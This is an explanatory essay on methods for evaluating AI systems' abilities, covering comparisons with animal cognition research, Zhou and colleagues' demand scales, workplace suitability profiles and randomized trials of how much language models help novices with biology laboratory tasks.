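Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the networks respond sensibly to features people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. The comparison is fair, but illusions rarely cause people serious trouble, whereas an attacker can alter pictures to fool a network. Anyone putting such a network in a car needs to know how often it fails and whether an attacker could make it fail.

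The argument also covers only isolated errors. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, so a system that made odd errors on most kinds of task would have little of it. Similarly, a high score on one kind of puzzle does not prove that a system has broad ability.

### Methods from the study of animals

Psychologists who study animals have spent more than a century working out what unfamiliar minds can do. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recommends these psychologists' methods for AI. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, is the best-known warning against overestimating an animal's abilities. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans gave the right answer only when he could see someone who knew it. Hans stopped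 tapping in response to small movements that people unconsciously made when he reached the right number.

Pfungst removed the suspected cue to see whether the ability disappeared. Evaluators can do the same with a language model. In 2024 Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. The models usually still did better than they would have by always picking the most common answer. Part of a score on such a test may therefore come from clues in the options.

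The simpler explanations worth testing depend on the subject. With a language model, one of the first things to check is whether it has memorised millions of arithmetic problems, which nobody needed to check with Hans. Hans could pick up cues from the experimenter's face, but a model can't see it, so that explanation doesn't need testing.

Animal researchers have also made the opposite mistake. In one test of whether dogs can keep track of a hidden object, the experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that the dogs couldn't follow the object. Later work found that the container distracted them, and several independent tests now suggest that dogs do have the ability.

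Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in language models' trouble with large sums. A model receives a long number as tokens of several digits each, so the digits in two numbers may not line up. Aaditya Singh and D. J. Strouse found in 2024 that models added far more accurately when commas made the digit groups line up. Both kinds of mistake are less likely when researchers use several tests with different incidental difficulties, as the dog researchers did.

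### Rating what each task demands

Even a well-controlled test gives only one result, and an evaluator usually wants to predict results on other tasks too. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) make such predictions by measuring tasks and systems on the same 18 scales: 11 for abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five for areas of knowledge, and two for other sources of difficulty (how unusual a question is and how long it takes). For each scale, a written guide with examples explains how to rate a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. In one classic puzzle, someone moves a marble while Sally is away, and the question is where she will look for it. This might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

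OpenAI's GPT-4o used the guides to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Fifteen language models then answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, calculated from questions that demand no more on any other scale. In a simple example from the 2025 preprint, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2.

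An ability in this sense is more stable than an average score. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, got 62% of a set of science questions right, and its ability in natural science was 4.3. If the testers had included each of the hardest questions 500 times, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. A model's ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike the statistical factors that researchers extract from the scores of many models.

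The scales can explain seemingly contradictory results. A small model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on one benchmark, 59.1% on a second and 13.3% on a third, although their designers said all three tested reasoning. The first requires little reasoning and the third requires a lot. The second requires less reasoning than the model is capable of, but it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each model to estimate the chance that the model would answer a question correctly, given the question's ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They measured the programs' accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a program gives a higher estimate to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones, AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from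 familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average score alone gives 0.5, the same as guessing, because every question gets the same estimate.

A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it did worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. But with an accuracy of 0.75, the program puts one pair in four in the wrong order, and most practical decisions concern new tasks.

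Good predictions also don't prove that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities. The preprint reported comparable accuracy with six of the scales, but the published paper reports that no subset came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. It is therefore unclear how many scales are needed to predict well.

### People behind the scales

Zhou and colleagues partly avoid the human template, because they don't assume that abilities correlate in machines as they do in people or combine the scales into a total based on human proportions. But they include only abilities that people can understand and describe, so a machine ability with no human name would not appear in the profile.

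The scales' units are also based on how many people can answer a question. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. The researchers based these proportions on how many people reach each stage of education, then extended them to the other scales. They did not test a large sample of people, and they leave proper calibration to future work.

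Five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings on 900 examples, with three rating each one. Their agreed ratings matched GPT-4o's with a score of 0.86, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. This shows that the guides are usable, but outsiders may interpret them less consistently than people who worked on the project.

Like METR's time horizons, the method could work only if how hard a task is for humans was a useful guide to how hard it is for machines. It evidently was, at least for these models on written questions, with each scale taken separately. But the scales barely cover sight and movement, and a task that any toddler can do would get a very low difficulty rating, however hard it was for a robot.

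Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence avoids human units, but nobody can calculate it. Zhou and colleagues' method produces scores that evaluators can obtain, though it relies on human units.

### Matching systems to jobs

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to jobs. Employers, like examiners, take basic abilities for granted in people. They don't advertise for someone who knows that objects still exist when out of sight, but they can't assume a machine knows it.

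The researchers started with 18 basic abilities, including several kinds of memory, planning and empathy. Two language models rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on how much of each ability they required. The models' ratings didn't agree for two of the abilities, so the researchers dropped those and merged the other 16 into eight groups, combining abilities that questions tended to require together. They then estimated the abilities of six AI systems from Google and OpenAI.

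In a separate survey, 410 employees in six fields, from warehouse work to programming, each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity they designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its estimated abilities, weighted by the employees' points.

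The six systems had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of hidden objects. The jobs were also similar, since employees in every field gave most of their points to planning, language and a few kinds of memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities.

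The survey would therefore have done little to help a company choose among these six systems, because the same system ranked first for every activity. It is more useful for deciding which work to hand over. At one company with 35 respondents, research and communication were the most promising candidates. The comparison between developers has little value, because all three OpenAI systems were small, cheap models.

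The method's main weakness is that employees rated how important an ability is, not how much of it the work requires. Reading may be essential to sorting post, but the job only requires reading addresses. The formula would still give a higher score to a system that could also interpret legal contracts. As Prunty and colleagues say, the scores compare systems and don't give the chance that a system will succeed.

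Employees may also overlook what they do without thinking. They seldom chose spatial reasoning or keeping track of objects, though many of them move goods around warehouses. Even a perfect account of how people do a job might not fit a machine that does it differently. Most of the test questions were text, and the systems had no tools, so an agent with a good record of where things are might do much better than its profile suggests.

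Prunty and colleagues tested their statistics on 20 simulated systems with known abilities and recovered the shapes of the profiles well, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis. Nobody has yet checked whether systems with higher suitability scores do better work, so the scores can at most help people decide what to try first. The consulting company Accenture, which advises businesses on using AI, supported the research.

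### Judging by the outcome

Evaluators can sometimes test for an outcome directly, without a list of abilities. To find out whether a system can break into computers, they can give it a program with a security flaw and see whether it gets in. A break-in that exposes a company's files does the same damage whether the system reasoned like a human expert or tried a billion inputs. Tests of whether a system can help with dangerous laboratory work can likewise measure whether the work succeeds.

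How much risk the system adds also depends on what people can do without it. If they can do something just as well with a search engine, a chatbot that helps them do it adds little risk. To measure the difference, researchers need a comparison group that works without the system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends assigning people at random to work with or without AI, so that the groups differ only by chance in other respects. These trials can still go wrong, for example if people in the comparison group secretly use AI or companies update their models halfway through.

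*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Many people had reason to expect a large effect because, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time without their usual safety filters. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

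| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully (one of the core tasks) | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The second row shows why the comparison group matters. More than two thirds of beginners could grow cells with a chatbot's help, but more than half managed it without one. A trial of the AI group alone would have made the chatbot's effect look alarmingly large.

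When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect on such tasks is therefore unlikely, but a doubling is still plausible. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

Several things could explain why models with expert-level scores helped so little. Beginners may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They also found that such advice had become more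 accurate by 2026, so the trial's result may not hold for current models.

The type of task also affects the result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of how much AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Several found no significant benefit, but in one, 57 beginners doing computer-based tasks were about four times as accurate with AI.

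A higher success rate in the laboratory doesn't translate directly into harm, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold benefit in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

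The right comparison group will also change over time. The trial's organisers had to block the AI summaries in search results to keep one group free of AI. People outside a laboratory don't have that restriction, so a company releasing a new model may need to compare it with the models people already have. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that many of the capability levels that trigger safety measures don't specify whether the people in the comparison have AI help. A trial of how much a system helps beginners will also miss the risk if the system can carry out an attack by itself.

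### When people are the right comparison

Comparing a machine with people is unavoidable when it may replace them. A hospital considering a program that reads X-rays needs to know whether the program would miss more tumours than the hospital's radiologists do.

Human performance can also provide a minimum standard for safety. A regulator might require driverless cars to have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers on the same roads. It would still have to decide which drivers to count, because an average that includes drunk drivers is easier to beat than one that includes only sober drivers. Human performance isn't always a sensible standard, though. A lift's brakes, for example, must hold far more weight than a person could.

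Finally, comparison with people makes results easier to understand. By Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb, Llama-3.1-405B's ability of 4.3 in natural science means it has an even chance of correctly answering questions that about one person in 2,000 could answer. That figure could be far off, however, because the scales have not yet been tested on a large sample of people.
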